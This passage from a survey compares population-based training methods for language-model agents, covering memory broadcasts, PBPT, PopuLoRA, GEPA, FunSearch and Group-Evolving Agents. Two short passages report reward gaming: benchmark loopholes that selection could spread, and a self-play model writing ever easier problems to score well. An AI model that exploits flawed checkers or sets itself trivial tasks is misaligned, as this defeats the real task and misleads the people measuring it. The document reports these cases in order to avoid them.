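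The test is good evidence that freezing isn't the source of the improvement. It can't show by itself that the broadcast is the source, because the version without graduation still had a population and selected a champion. The evidence for the broadcast has to come from the comparison with Reflexion, which the researchers describe as isolated single-stream learning. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing how many episodes each side played, and the abstract gives no episode budget for either.

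If ten FORGE members each play as many episodes as one Reflexion agent, the comparison is compute-matched per member, but FORGE uses ten times as many episodes in total. In the earlier calculation with three lessons, a single agent that trains for 40 stages, the combined total for the ten agents, has a 99% chance of learning all three. That is slightly better than the 94% chance for the population with broadcasts. Copying would save time, because ten agents can play at once, but it wouldn't reduce the total number of episodes needed.

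Real agents don't learn as steadily as the one in this calculation, and some stall, as the Reflexion agent did in WebShop. A stalled agent could play forty more episodes and learn nothing, whereas a copy of a better agent's memory would help it at once. The case for broadcast is therefore strongest where lone agents stall. Running a single Reflexion agent on the whole population's budget and plotting its score would show whether lone agents stall in CAGE-2.

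Selection could also produce much of the gain without repeated broadcasts. Suppose four isolated agents finish training with average returns of −20, −35, −50 and −95, for an overall average of −50. If the researchers then copied the first agent's memory to the other three, and its score was not luck, all four would average about −20. That 60% improvement is well within the range FORGE reports over Reflexion, even though the agents would have learned in isolation until the end.

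A better baseline would therefore be a set of independent Reflexion agents, matched to FORGE in number of agents and total episodes, with the best memory copied only once, at the end. If FORGE still won, the repeated broadcasts would explain its advantage. *SAGE* (2026) uses a related design to study how agents learn from one another. It runs the same fixed population through two loops with matched computation: one where agents can learn from public records of the whole group, such as past attempts, rankings and feedback, and one where each agent develops alone. It also varies the form of the public record to separate useful information from clutter.

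### One network and one attacker

Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that all of FORGE's evidence comes from CAGE-2 with one attacker, B-line. B-line starts with partial knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to its target. It follows a script and never reacts to the defender, and the network's layout doesn't change.

These conditions suit a broadcast unusually well. The agents start without a map, so some of their most useful notes are facts about the network, such as which machine the attacker tends to reach after a certain user machine. Such a fact is just as useful to every other agent, because they all defend the same network against the same script. Four agents defending different companies would gain much less from one another's notes, and a champion's memory could even do harm if it led the others to guard a machine that mattered only in the champion's network.

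CAGE-2 comes with a second attacker, Meander. *Ask the Expert* (2026), which uses a language model to guide a reinforcement-learning defender, evaluated its method against both attackers and over 100 steps instead of 30. FORGE's memories could also be tested against Meander with little extra work. The agents would learn against B-line, then face Meander with their memories frozen. A large drop in the score would suggest that the memories describe one attack, while a similar score would suggest that they contain something closer to general skill in defence.

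In practice, tools change as well as opponents. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents while their tools or fellow agents change, and measures how later learning affects their performance on earlier tasks. When the tools of multi-agent systems changed, no design with a lasting memory did better on this measure than a system with no memory, which scored highest at +2.3%. Memory did help single agents retain what they had learned. These results don't test a broadcast, but they give reason to doubt that FORGE's gains on a fixed network would carry over unchanged to one where the tools keep changing.

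## The case for copying weights and training settings between models

Unlike FORGE, which can only change a model's input, Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT) changes the model itself. Xu and colleagues published PBPT in November 2026. It applies the 2017 algorithm to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually with a population of eight copies of one language model.

### Keep, perturb or replace

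A member's fitness is its accuracy on validation tasks, which appear in neither the training set nor the final test. Each new validation score triggers one of three actions. Under "keep", the member goes on training as before. Under "perturb", it keeps its weights but mutates its settings. Under "replace", it copies another member's weights, mixes the two members' settings and then mutates the result.

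The rule is cautious. In a population of eight, the top three always carry on unchanged, and so do the three in the middle. Only the bottom quarter, the last two, can change, and what happens to them depends on how far they trail the champion. Let b be the champion's score, f the trailing member's score and s the standard deviation of all the scores. The program replaces the member if

b − f > max(s, 0.05b).

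If the gap is too small for that, the program perturbs the member as long as

b − f > max(0.1s, 0.02b).

Suppose the eight scores are 80, 79.5, 79, 78.5, 78, 77.5, 77 and 70. The standard deviation is about 3, so the threshold for replacing a member is 4 points (5% of 80) and the threshold for perturbing one is 1.6. The member at 70 trails the best by 10 points and copies a better one. The member at 77 trails by 3 and only perturbs its settings. If all eight scores were within 1.6 points of each other, no member would change.

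Petrenko, the lead researcher on DexPBT, also worked on the earlier PBPT. PBPT waited less time before changing members and chose which to change by rank alone, regardless of the size of the performance gap.

The thresholds give some protection against luck. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, each member tries all 229 validation puzzles twice, so chance can easily move a score near 80% by a point or two. The protection is weaker on AppWorld, which tests personal-assistant agents and has only 55 validation tasks. Chance can move a score there by three or four points, about as much as the gap that triggers a copy.

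### What a member copies

The program draws a donor at random from a pool that holds the current top three members and up to ten versions saved earlier in the run that scored at least as well as the current champion. The saved versions can come from any member, including the one the program is about to overwrite. If the whole population gets worse, its members can therefore return to a state from before the decline. But a saved version whose high score was partly luck also stays in the pool, because the program keeps every record until the run ends.

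The trailing member copies the donor's weights and optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its next steps. In the crossover step, the member then has an even chance of keeping its own value for each training setting or taking the donor's. Finally, the program mutates the numerical settings by the same rule as DexPBT and flips each on/off setting with a one-in-five chance.

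For example, a member with a learning rate of 0.00004 and six attempts per task might copy a donor with a learning rate of 0.00008 and twelve attempts. After the coin tosses, it could have the donor's learning rate and its own six attempts, and a mutation could then raise the learning rate to 0.0001. In the 2017 algorithm, the copy would have started from all of the donor's settings. Crossover keeps about half of the recipient's settings, so the population can lose a line of weights without losing all the settings that went with it. However, some of the resulting combinations are untested, and crossover may separate two settings that worked well together.

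PBPT can change more than twenty settings, including batch size and whether to use GSPO or RLOO, two formulas for turning rewards into weight updates. On Enigmata, it can also change how often each of 35 puzzle families appears in training.

### A clock that counts hours

Like DexPBT, PBPT compares a late starter with older versions of its rivals, but it measures progress in hours instead of simulated experience. Each member's clock counts the time spent on training, evaluation and restarts, and stops when the cluster suspends the member's job. When a member at hour 20 gets a new score, the program compares it with the latest score each rival had by its own hour 20, even if some rivals are now at hour 50.

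A donor can't have trained for longer than the recipient at the time of the copy, and the recipient's training count continues from its own value afterward. The final model's lineage therefore contains at most one member's worth of training, although the search used eight members' worth.

Measuring training in hours instead of steps favours settings that make each step fast. On Enigmata, the population tended at first towards large updates based on few attempts per task, which are noisy but fast. Later the learning rate fell and the number of attempts per task tended to rise. Xu and colleagues explain that useful learning signals become scarcer late in training, when precision matters more. The result is a schedule, as in 2017, but the best lineage moved back and forth between quite different ways of training to reach it.

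A member must train for at least 30 minutes before its first change, and the comparison needs scores from half the population, including its own. After each change, the member gets at least 40 minutes to recover. Copies were much rarer than this minimum allows in a run of 66 hours. The eight-member run on Enigmata had 82, or about ten per member. PBPT also uses copying to deal with failures. If a member crashes or produces no new score for two and a half hours, the program forces it to replace or perturb.

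### Eight coupled learners against eight separate ones

Xu and colleagues compared PBPT with eight independent runs on four benchmarks. Enigmata includes puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper. Nvidia's Nemotron mixes mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following. Gaia2 simulates a phone with email, chat, a calendar and contacts. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to operate simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Gmail.

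The models were from the Qwen3.5 family, with 9 billion parameters for Gaia2 and 4 billion for the other three benchmarks. Each learner had four B200 GPUs, for 90 hours on Gaia2 and 66 hours on each of the others. Each side therefore used 2,880 GPU-hours on Gaia2 and 2,112 on each of the others, so the comparison is compute-matched both per member and in total. Evaluation runs on the same GPUs and slows training, so the compute PBPT uses for scoring counts toward its total.

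The researchers first had to repair Enigmata. More than half of the boards for one sliding puzzle were unsolvable, so a model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the marks for that family. The checker for an arithmetic game also accepted operators that the rules forbid. Selection copies whatever scores well, so either trick could have spread quickly through a population, which is a practical reason to fix the measurement before copying anything.

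The results below are accuracies on 998 test puzzles, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "best-validated" member has the highest validation score over that period, and the "worst-validated" member has the lowest.

| Starting settings | Method | Mean of all 8 | Best-validated | Worst-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Tuned | PBPT without mutation | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
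| Tuned | PBPT | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Poor | Independent runs | 40.9 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Poor | PBPT without mutation | 70.1 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Poor | PBPT | 76.4 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

Xu and colleagues chose the poor settings by hand as values someone might plausibly use before careful tuning, with twice the learning rate, twice as many passes over each batch of attempts and looser limits on each update. The independent runs improved for a while, then got much worse and never recovered. The population kept improving. By the end, its median learning rate had fallen from 0.0001 to 0.000027, and the number of attempts per task had risen from four to ten. Starting from the poor settings lowered PBPT's score by only about one point.

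The 35-point lead over the independent runs depends partly on when the researchers measured it. The table scores the independent runs after they collapsed, while PBPT can return to earlier versions as part of its normal operation. Anyone who sees an independent run collapse can also go back to the best version saved before then, so a stricter baseline would use the best-validated version from the whole of each run. PBPT would probably still score higher, since it kept improving, but its lead would be smaller.

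### If only one model will go into use

Most people who train eight models want to deploy only the one with the best validation score, so the mean of all eight matters little to them. Starting from tuned settings on Enigmata, PBPT raised the mean by 2.2 points but the best-validated member by only 0.1, or about one puzzle out of 998. Eight independent runs vary more, which helps when only the best is kept.

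Picking the wrong model matters less with PBPT. If a noisy validation test led someone to pick the model with the lowest validation score instead of the highest, they would lose five points among the independent runs but about one within the PBPT population.

On the other benchmarks the best-validated member usually gained more, although not always:

| Test | Mean, independent | Mean, PBPT | Best-validated, independent | Best-validated, PBPT |
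|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron, 9-billion model | 55.0 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT also led on Gaia2. On AppWorld's challenge tasks, the independent run with the highest validation score beat the PBPT member with the highest validation score by four points. The PBPT member with the lowest validation score got 67.2 on those tasks, three points more than the member with the highest, so the ranking on 55 validation tasks was a poor guide to performance on the 417 challenge tasks. The independent run may therefore have won by luck, but someone following the normal procedure would still have deployed it.

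On Nemotron, PBPT's best-validated member beat that of a random search by only 0.1 to 2 points. For the random search, Xu and colleagues trained eight learners that began with the same mutated settings as the PBPT population but never copied one another or changed settings afterwards. Many did badly, and their mean score was only 45.9, but the best-validated one scored 60.0. PBPT's best-validated member scored 62.0 in the main experiment and 60.1 when the researchers repeated it. Copying clearly helped on AppWorld's normal tasks, where the random search's best-validated member scored only 72.8.

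The case for PBPT is therefore strongest for someone who doesn't yet have good settings or whose runs are unstable. Someone with well-tuned settings and a reliable validation test may do just as well with independent runs.

### Copying did more than mutation

In the version without mutation, all eight members shared the same settings throughout and differed only by chance. Copying still raised the mean on Enigmata from 40.9 to 70.1 when the settings were poor, and mutation added another 6.3 points. With tuned settings, mutation added nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their problem with two weights, where copying brought most of the gain.

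Copying can help even when members have identical settings, because it spreads one run's lucky discoveries to the others, as it did in the 2017 game experiments. It also gives more of the remaining computation to a model that is already doing well. When every run eventually collapses, the saved versions in the donor pool probably matter even more.

Changing settings without copying weights helped much less than doing both. On Nemotron, Xu and colleagues ran a population whose weak members mutated their settings but never copied another member's weights. Its mean was 52.2, compared with 49.3 for independent runs and 60.6 for full PBPT.

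Another experiment tested whether PBPT's gain came only from finding better settings. The researchers combined the final settings of the Nemotron population into one configuration, using the median for numbers and a majority vote for on/off choices, and trained eight new independent learners with it from scratch. These learners beat the original independent runs but fell short of PBPT, which is good evidence that the population's settings were better than the hand-tuned ones but don't explain the whole gain on their own. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gain came from copying weights and how much from changing the settings at the right time. Ho and colleagues separated these two effects for image distortions by replaying a whole schedule on a new network, and the same test would work here.

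Some of PBPT's gain could also have come from changing the evaluation temperature, rather than from training. This temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words during a test, and PBPT could change it while the independent runs kept theirs fixed. When PBPT's temperature was also fixed, its mean on Nemotron fell by two points to 58.6, still more than nine points ahead of the independent runs.

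### How many populations stand behind each result

Xu and colleagues ran one population per condition, except for the main Nemotron experiment, which they ran twice. The mean was 60.6 in the first run and 59.8 in the second.

The eight members of a PBPT population can't substitute for repeated experiments. With the 9-billion-parameter model on Nemotron, their test scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, against 3.4 for the independent runs. But members that copy each other's weights share ancestors, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how a second population would turn out. The repeated Nemotron experiment is more useful, and suggests that populations can differ by about a point in mean score and about two points in best-validated score. The gains of eleven points on Nemotron and eight on AppWorld's normal tasks are much larger than these differences, but the best-validated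 member's gain of 0.1 points on Enigmata is far too small to be evidence of an improvement.

With 16 members and twice the total computation, the highest score on the Enigmata test was 81.0%, compared with 79.4% for eight members. The same caution applies here, because each figure is the best single result from any member at any time, and a larger population with more test results has more chances of a lucky one.

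### Letting a language model make the decisions

PBPT's rules are simple arithmetic, and a language model could in principle do better. It could read the training logs, work out why a member had stalled and choose a change to fix it. It could also mutate things that a random factor can't, such as a prompt or the harness. Xu and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that current systems "remain fragile and highly sensitive to prompting, agent choice" and how the researchers described the possible changes.

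Language models have done better at a narrower version of the job. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to monitor a single training run and rewrite the code that updates the weights, for example when the training loss suddenly rises. On image and language tasks without a tuned recipe, the agent matched or beat the best off-the-shelf recipe. These conditions are close to those in which PBPT helps most. An agent that can repair a single run might remove part of the need for a population, but testing this would require giving both methods the same computation, including what the agent uses.

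### PopuLoRA: teachers and students

In PBPT, the tasks stay fixed while the models change. PopuLoRA, a system from May 2026, also uses a population to produce the tasks. It builds on Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model writes small programming problems and learns by solving them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. This arrangement lets a model do well by setting itself easy problems. PopuLoRA's single-agent baseline wrote steadily simpler problems during training. The most trivial one from step 100 was a program that multiplies a number by three.

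PopuLoRA assigns writing problems and solving them to different members of the population. All members are rank-32 adapters on one frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, four teachers wrote problems and four students solved them. A student might have to work out a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Teachers get a higher reward for valid problems that their student finds hard, so they no longer benefit from writing easy ones. By step 50, one teacher had written a program that sorts a list and adds to each number the sum of its digits, turning [21, 14] into [19, 24].

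PopuLoRA rates its adapters with TrueSkill, a system for head-to-head games, because each student faces different problems and the share it solves isn't a fair measure of skill. Each adapter has an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. If a student solves fewer of a teacher's problems than expected, the teacher wins the match and both ratings change. PopuLoRA uses the ratings to arrange close matches, and every ten training steps it replaces the weakest of the four teachers and the weakest of the four students.

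The ranking for this replacement uses μ − kσ, a cautious estimate of skill. With k = 1, an adapter with μ = 27 and σ = 1 scores 26, while one with μ = 28 and σ = 4 scores 24. The second has a higher μ, but its skill is less certain, so it is more likely to be replaced. This protects the population from an adapter that won a few lucky matches, but it risks discarding a good one that has played too few.

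### Changing the weights directly

PBPT copies weights exactly and mutates the settings. PopuLoRA instead gives every adapter the same fixed settings and changes the weights, which takes seconds. Several of its methods first break each matrix correction BA into 32 directions of change, each with its own strength.

| Method | Parents | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Structured mutation | 1 | Changes the strengths at random and rotates the directions slightly |
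| Selective noise | 1 | Adds random noise to a third of the adapter's parts |
| Masking | 1 | Deletes about 30% of the directions, chosen at random |
| Full noise | 1 | Adds random noise to every part |
| Drop and rescale | 2 | Deletes 70% of each parent's numbers, scales up the rest and averages them |
| Layer-wise crossover | 2 | Takes each part from one parent or the other by coin toss |
| Subspace crossover | 2 | Joins some directions from one parent to others from the second |
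| Extrapolation | 2 | Moves from the first parent to the second and up to half as far again |

Averaging the B and A matrices of two trained adapters separately can erase what both adapters learned, because the model uses the product of B and A. Suppose that each matrix is a single number. One parent has B = 1 and A = 1, and the other has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the two parents have the same effect. But averaging the matrices separately gives the child B = 0 and A = 0, so its product is 0 and its adapter has no effect.

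Real adapters don't fail this badly. In separate tests of the eight methods, every child regained its parent's level of reward within 10 to 20 training steps. When the parents had trained on different kinds of problem, the child could solve both kinds. But PopuLoRA makes a replacement every ten steps, so a child may face the next round before it has recovered. PopuLoRA also states that these methods only rearrange existing skills, and that new behaviour comes from the training that follows.

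### What the teachers and students achieved

The developers compared PopuLoRA with the single-agent version on three programming and seven mathematics benchmarks. They also trained a version with only one teacher and one student. The table shows the students' average scores on six of the ten benchmarks and the average over all ten.

| Benchmark | Single agent | 1 teacher, 1 student | 4 teachers, 4 students |
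|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16.5 | 17.3 | 27.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 79.0 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| MATH-500 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 23.3 | 22.8 | 30.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 85.6 | 89.5 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Average of all ten | 42.3 | 45.4 | 45.5 |

The gain on LiveCodeBench is very large, and the four teachers scored 27.1 there, almost as high as the students. Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. The developers write that the population's average beat the single agent on all ten benchmarks, but in their detailed scores it was behind on GSM8K and AIME 2024.

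The comparison with one teacher and one student is more damaging to the case for a population. Neither model has a rival in its own role to copy from, yet the student's overall average was practically the same as that of the four students, and it scored higher on seven of the ten benchmarks. The four students made up the difference mainly on LiveCodeBench and Minerva. The developers conclude that the improvement comes mainly from separating teacher from student.

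A version with eight teachers and eight students averaged 42.5, but the developers tested it after 100 training steps instead of 200, so the lower score doesn't show that larger populations are worse. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of copying, which would require a run with four teachers and four students trained for the full 200 steps without replacements.

Each PopuLoRA adapter uses as much computation as the single agent, so the eight adapters make eight times as many attempts and updates in total. The program can process them together because they share one frozen model. The run took 80 hours, compared with 61 for the single agent on the same machine.

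The highest scores in the study are in a row labelled "best", which averages 47.1. Nobody could deploy a model with that score, because the developers picked the best adapter for each benchmark after seeing the test results, so the row can combine up to eight different adapters. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, the best adapter solved three and the worst solved one. Picking the winner after such a test favours lucky adapters, and a user has to choose one adapter before seeing any of the answers. Users could choose by TrueSkill rating, but someone would first have to check that a high rating predicts a high score on outside benchmarks.

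The row of worst scores is better evidence, because picking the lowest result each time biases the comparison against PopuLoRA. Those scores average 43.6, still above the single agent's 42.3. Most of that lead comes from LiveCodeBench, where the worst adapter scored 26.9.

### More varied problems

PopuLoRA's clearest success was that its problems became more complex. The developers measured each program's length, nesting, number of variables and number of possible paths, and all four rose over time for the population but fell for the single agent. The students' share of solved problems went up and down as teachers and students took turns pulling ahead, while the single agent soon solved nearly everything it set itself. Scores during training were therefore a misleading way to compare the two, because they favored the single agent.

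The developers also divided the space of possible programs into 4,096 cells and tracked how many the population had filled. Its coverage kept growing through all 200 steps, while the single agent's levelled off early. Four teachers write more programs per step than one agent, so some of this difference would appear even without selection. Coverage was also calculated differently for the two, using filled cells for the population and the total number of archived problems divided by 4,096 for the single agent. The complexity measures don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

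### When copying adapters made a model worse

In both PBPT and PopuLoRA, each member is a learner that could work alone. Kumaresan (2026), in *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures*, tested copying among adapters that work together. One small model of about 150 million parameters held sixteen adapters, and a router chose four of them for each piece of text. The program removed weak adapters, blended part of each one's weights into a similar adapter, and filled the empty places with mutated copies of the strongest.

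Kumaresan tested the full system's parts separately and found that a better router accounted for the whole improvement, which had seemed to come from evolution. Adding the cycle of removal and copying to the better router raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 3%. The evidence is weak, because each version had only three runs and the result barely reached statistical significance in one comparison and missed it in another.

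A plausible reason for the difference from PBPT is that a complete model gains everything a better model can do when it copies that model. When one adapter in a team of sixteen becomes a near-copy of another, however, the router may gain little from the second copy and lose whatever the old adapter contributed, even if that adapter looked weak when tested alone.

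## The case for keeping several lines alive instead of copying one winner

Researchers who object to copying one winner argue that a lower-scoring agent, like a weak-looking adapter, may have a part that a later, better solution needs. In the refund shop, for example, once B's memory has replaced D's, the shop can relearn D's rule only after an agent repeats the coupon mistake.

This argument only works if the search can later combine parts from different lines. It also needs a way to identify which weak lines are useful, since keeping every line would use up the budget.

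### Breeding prompts with a language model

Two methods from 2023 showed how to run an evolutionary search on text. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, kept a population of 50. Each member had two task prompts, which told a language model how to answer questions, and a mutation prompt, which told it how to rewrite a task prompt. To mutate a task prompt P, the program joined it to the mutation prompt M and gave both to the model:

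P′ = LLM(M + P).

Under one mutation prompt, the model had to restate the instruction without using any of its original words. The mutation prompts evolved too, because the program sometimes had the model "summarize and improve" one of them. Fernando, who had also worked on the 2017 algorithm, compared this to population-based training, with mutation prompts in place of learning rates.

In every generation, the program paired the members at random and scored them on 100 training questions. It then replaced the loser of each pair with a mutated copy of the winner, so 25 of the 50 members were overwritten each time. An earlier prompt-search method had stopped improving after about three rounds, which Fernando and colleagues blamed partly on a loss of diversity. They therefore had some mutations generate new prompts from the task description. Other mutations showed the model a list of the current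 prompts, without near-duplicates, and asked it to continue the list. When the list ran from worst to best, the model tended to imitate the last entries. The researchers kept that order but told the model that the list ran from best to worst, and the new prompts seemed to become more varied.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method scored 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for a rival prompt optimizer. The winning prompt was essentially the word "SOLUTION". Few people would have expected it to win, which is some reason not to discard odd members of the population too early.

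After each mutation, Promptbreeder's crossover had a 10% chance of replacing a member's task prompt with another member's whole task prompt. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had the model blend two prompts and then alter the result. Suppose one refund prompt reads "Find the order by its number, then refund the list price" and another reads "Find the order by name, then refund the amount paid". A good child would be "Find the order by its number, then refund the amount paid". A conventional genetic algorithm would cut both texts and join the pieces, which usually produces a broken sentence. A language model can keep the child readable, but it may not take the better half of each parent.

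EvoPrompt came in two versions with different rules for survival. In the genetic version, ten new prompts competed with the ten existing ones and the ten with the highest scores survived, so one successful family of prompts could fill the population. In the differential evolution version, each prompt competed only with its own child, so a strong family couldn't push out the rest.

Differential evolution did slightly better than the other version on average over seven classification tasks (77.1% against 76.3%). It led by five points at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. It also did better when the researchers started from their ten worst prompts. This is only weak evidence for the gentler survival rule, because the two versions also wrote new prompts differently.

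### GEPA: keep whatever is best at something

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, has a more precise rule for choosing which weak lines to develop further. It starts with one prompt and builds a pool. In each round, it picks a parent from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training tasks. A language model reads the transcripts, scores and error messages, then rewrites the prompt to produce a child. If the child beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool without overwriting any existing prompt and scores it on every validation example.

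To choose a parent, the program finds the best score on each validation example and shortlists every prompt that reaches it on at least one. It then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Here is how this could work in the refund shop, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Two customers share a name | Parcel has shipped | Item is damaged | Customer used a coupon | Average |
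|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Prompt 1 has the highest average. A rule that kept the two prompts with the highest averages would keep Prompts 1 and 2, although Prompt 2 can't do anything that Prompt 1 can't. GEPA keeps Prompts 1 and 3. It drops Prompt 2, even though Prompt 2 ties for the best score on shipped parcels, because Prompt 1 dominates it. GEPA then picks a parent at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each prompt has the best score, so Prompt 1 has a three-quarters chance of being picked and Prompt 3 has a one-quarter chance.

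The rule can prevent even the prompt with the highest average from becoming a parent. For example, one prompt might score 0.8 on all four examples, while a second scores 1 on the first two and 0 on the others, and a third does the reverse. The first prompt isn't the best on any example, so it can't be a parent. It stays in the pool, though. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that the pruning affects only the choice of parents, and that GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average at the end of the search.

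Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule against two alternatives on four tasks, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| How the program picked parents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting prompts, no search | 48.8 |
| Always the highest average | 54.9 |
| From the four highest averages | 54.0 |
| From the prompts that are best on some example | 61.3 |

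Always picking the top scorer produced an early gain and then stalled, as the program kept revising one strategy. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it ended at 30.4, below the starting prompt's 36.9. Keeping several lines helped when the program chose them for their different strengths. Keeping the four with the highest average scores was no better than keeping one, probably because prompts with high averages tend to resemble each other.

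Combining the lines afterwards was less reliable. GEPA has an optional merge step for systems with several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and one for summarizing the results. The step takes each prompt from the line that improved that prompt most. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging raised the average gain over six tasks from 12.2 to 13.3 points. With Qwen3 8B, it lowered the gain from 9.6 to 7.2, and the IFBench score fell from 38.6 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that GEPA merged at the wrong time, since merging should help most once the lines have become good at different things.

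### Islands

Dividing a population into islands is a compromise between one population and many independent runs. The islands are groups that evolve separately, so a strong member can take over its own island but not the others. From time to time, the program empties the worst islands and restarts them with copies of members from the better ones.

The best-known example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch found cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) larger than those mathematicians had known. FunSearch ranks each island by its best program. At a reset, it deletes everything on the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best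 program on a randomly chosen surviving island. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor for longer programs, combines islands with a grid that stores the best program of each kind.

With ten islands, a reset leaves five untouched and restarts the other five from as many as five different champions. A broadcast like FORGE's would leave all ten with one champion's line. Resetting islands still loses useful work, because any good parts of a losing island's solutions are discarded with the rest. Islands also waste effort between resets, because a good trick found on one has to be rediscovered on the other nine or wait for a reset to spread.

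### Group-Evolving Agents: share the experience, keep the agents

Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) is meant to spread discoveries among agents immediately, without replacing any of them. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) applied it to programming agents that rewrite their own harness, including their tools and workflow. They compared it with their implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system that archives every working version of an agent and lets each new version learn only from its own ancestors.

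GEA also has an archive, but it chooses parents for being both good and unusual. It records which test tasks each agent solved and measures how much two agents' records differ. If two agents each solved 25 tasks and 20 of those were the same, the distance between them is 1 − 20/25 = 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most like it. GEA then ranks the archive by

score = success rate × √novelty.

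An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves multiplied by the square root of its novelty. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it ranks higher. Novelty can therefore decide the ranking, although Weng and colleagues describe it as a mild bias. If the archive holds four other agents that solve exactly the same tasks as the champion, the champion's novelty and score are both zero.

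The top two agents become parents. GEA collects each parent's changes to its own code, its attempt at a task it failed, the full log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents receive all of this material, and each decides what to improve and patches its own code to produce one child. A child joins the archive alongside its parents if it runs and can do basic programming. An agent can therefore adopt another's tool while keeping everything else it has.

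| Measure | Isolated evolution | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Useful tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Ancestors that contributed to the best agent | 9 | 17 |
| Rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Both methods produced the same number of agents with the same schedule of models, and a full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000 for each, so they used roughly the same total compute.

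The tool count is the most direct evidence for sharing. Isolated evolution had discovered all four tools that its best agent lacked, but they were on other branches and never reached it. The number of ancestors is weaker evidence, because a child that reads two agents' records will nearly always have more ancestors than a child that reads one. The repair test also favors GEA, because it paired the broken agent with a working relative, whereas the isolated agent had to repair itself alone. Copying the working relative over the broken agent would have fixed the bug immediately.

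The SWE-bench scores also need care. A score of 56.7% isn't possible on the full benchmark of 500 tasks, but it matches 34 out of 60, and the two smaller test sets that the researchers used for screening have 60 tasks combined. GEA's 71.0% is possible on the full benchmark, so the comparison may be between a score on 500 tasks and one on 60, where chance can easily move the result by six points. Weng and colleagues also stress that GEA's fifth-best agent, at 58.3%, beat the best isolated agent, but on 60 tasks that is a lead of one task.

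A larger gap in the evidence is that GEA changed both how it chooses parents, by considering novelty, and how much they share. No experiment tested either change alone, and every group had two members. The 20-point gain on Polyglot is probably too large to be luck, but it could come from either change.

Sharing experience doesn't guarantee variety. GEA's three best agents on SWE-bench all contain the same three patches, which together account for 42 points of improvement. Some of this similarity may come from common ancestry. But agents that read the same records and are optimized for the same score will tend to make the same improvements, even if no program replaces one agent with a copy of another.

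### EvoChamber: specialists who teach

*EVOCHAMBER* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controls which agents learn from which, to keep them different. It starts with 20 identical agents, each with an empty memory, and gives them a long stream of tasks in labelled categories. The model's weights never change.

Three agents work on each task. The agent with the best record in the task's category leads. A second joins because it also has a good record, has worked well with the leader before or has different strengths. The third is usually an agent with little experience in that category, which stops a few strong agents from doing all the work. Each agent's record starts at 0.5 and moves 30% of the way towards the latest result, so one success raises it to 0.65.

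If the team fails or its members disagree, they compare their attempts, propose lessons and criticize one another's proposals. The program adds each lesson that survives this criticism to the memories of agents whose record in that category is below the median. Lessons pass mostly from stronger agents to weaker ones, and every agent keeps what it had already learned.

Every ten tasks, the program also reviews the population:

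- It forks agents in the top 10%, giving each clone a full copy of the memory and a description that emphasizes the parent's strongest subject.
- It merges two agents whose skills are nearly identical.
- It prunes an agent that has stayed below 80% of the population's average for ten tasks in a row, and deletes its memory.
- It seeds a new agent with an empty memory when no existing agent is good at a new kind of task or the population falls below 15.

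The comparison included EvoMem, in which each agent keeps its lessons to itself, and MemCollab, which gives the same lessons to everyone. These are percentages with Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Single agent | EvoMem | MemCollab | EvoChamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 29.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 63.9 |
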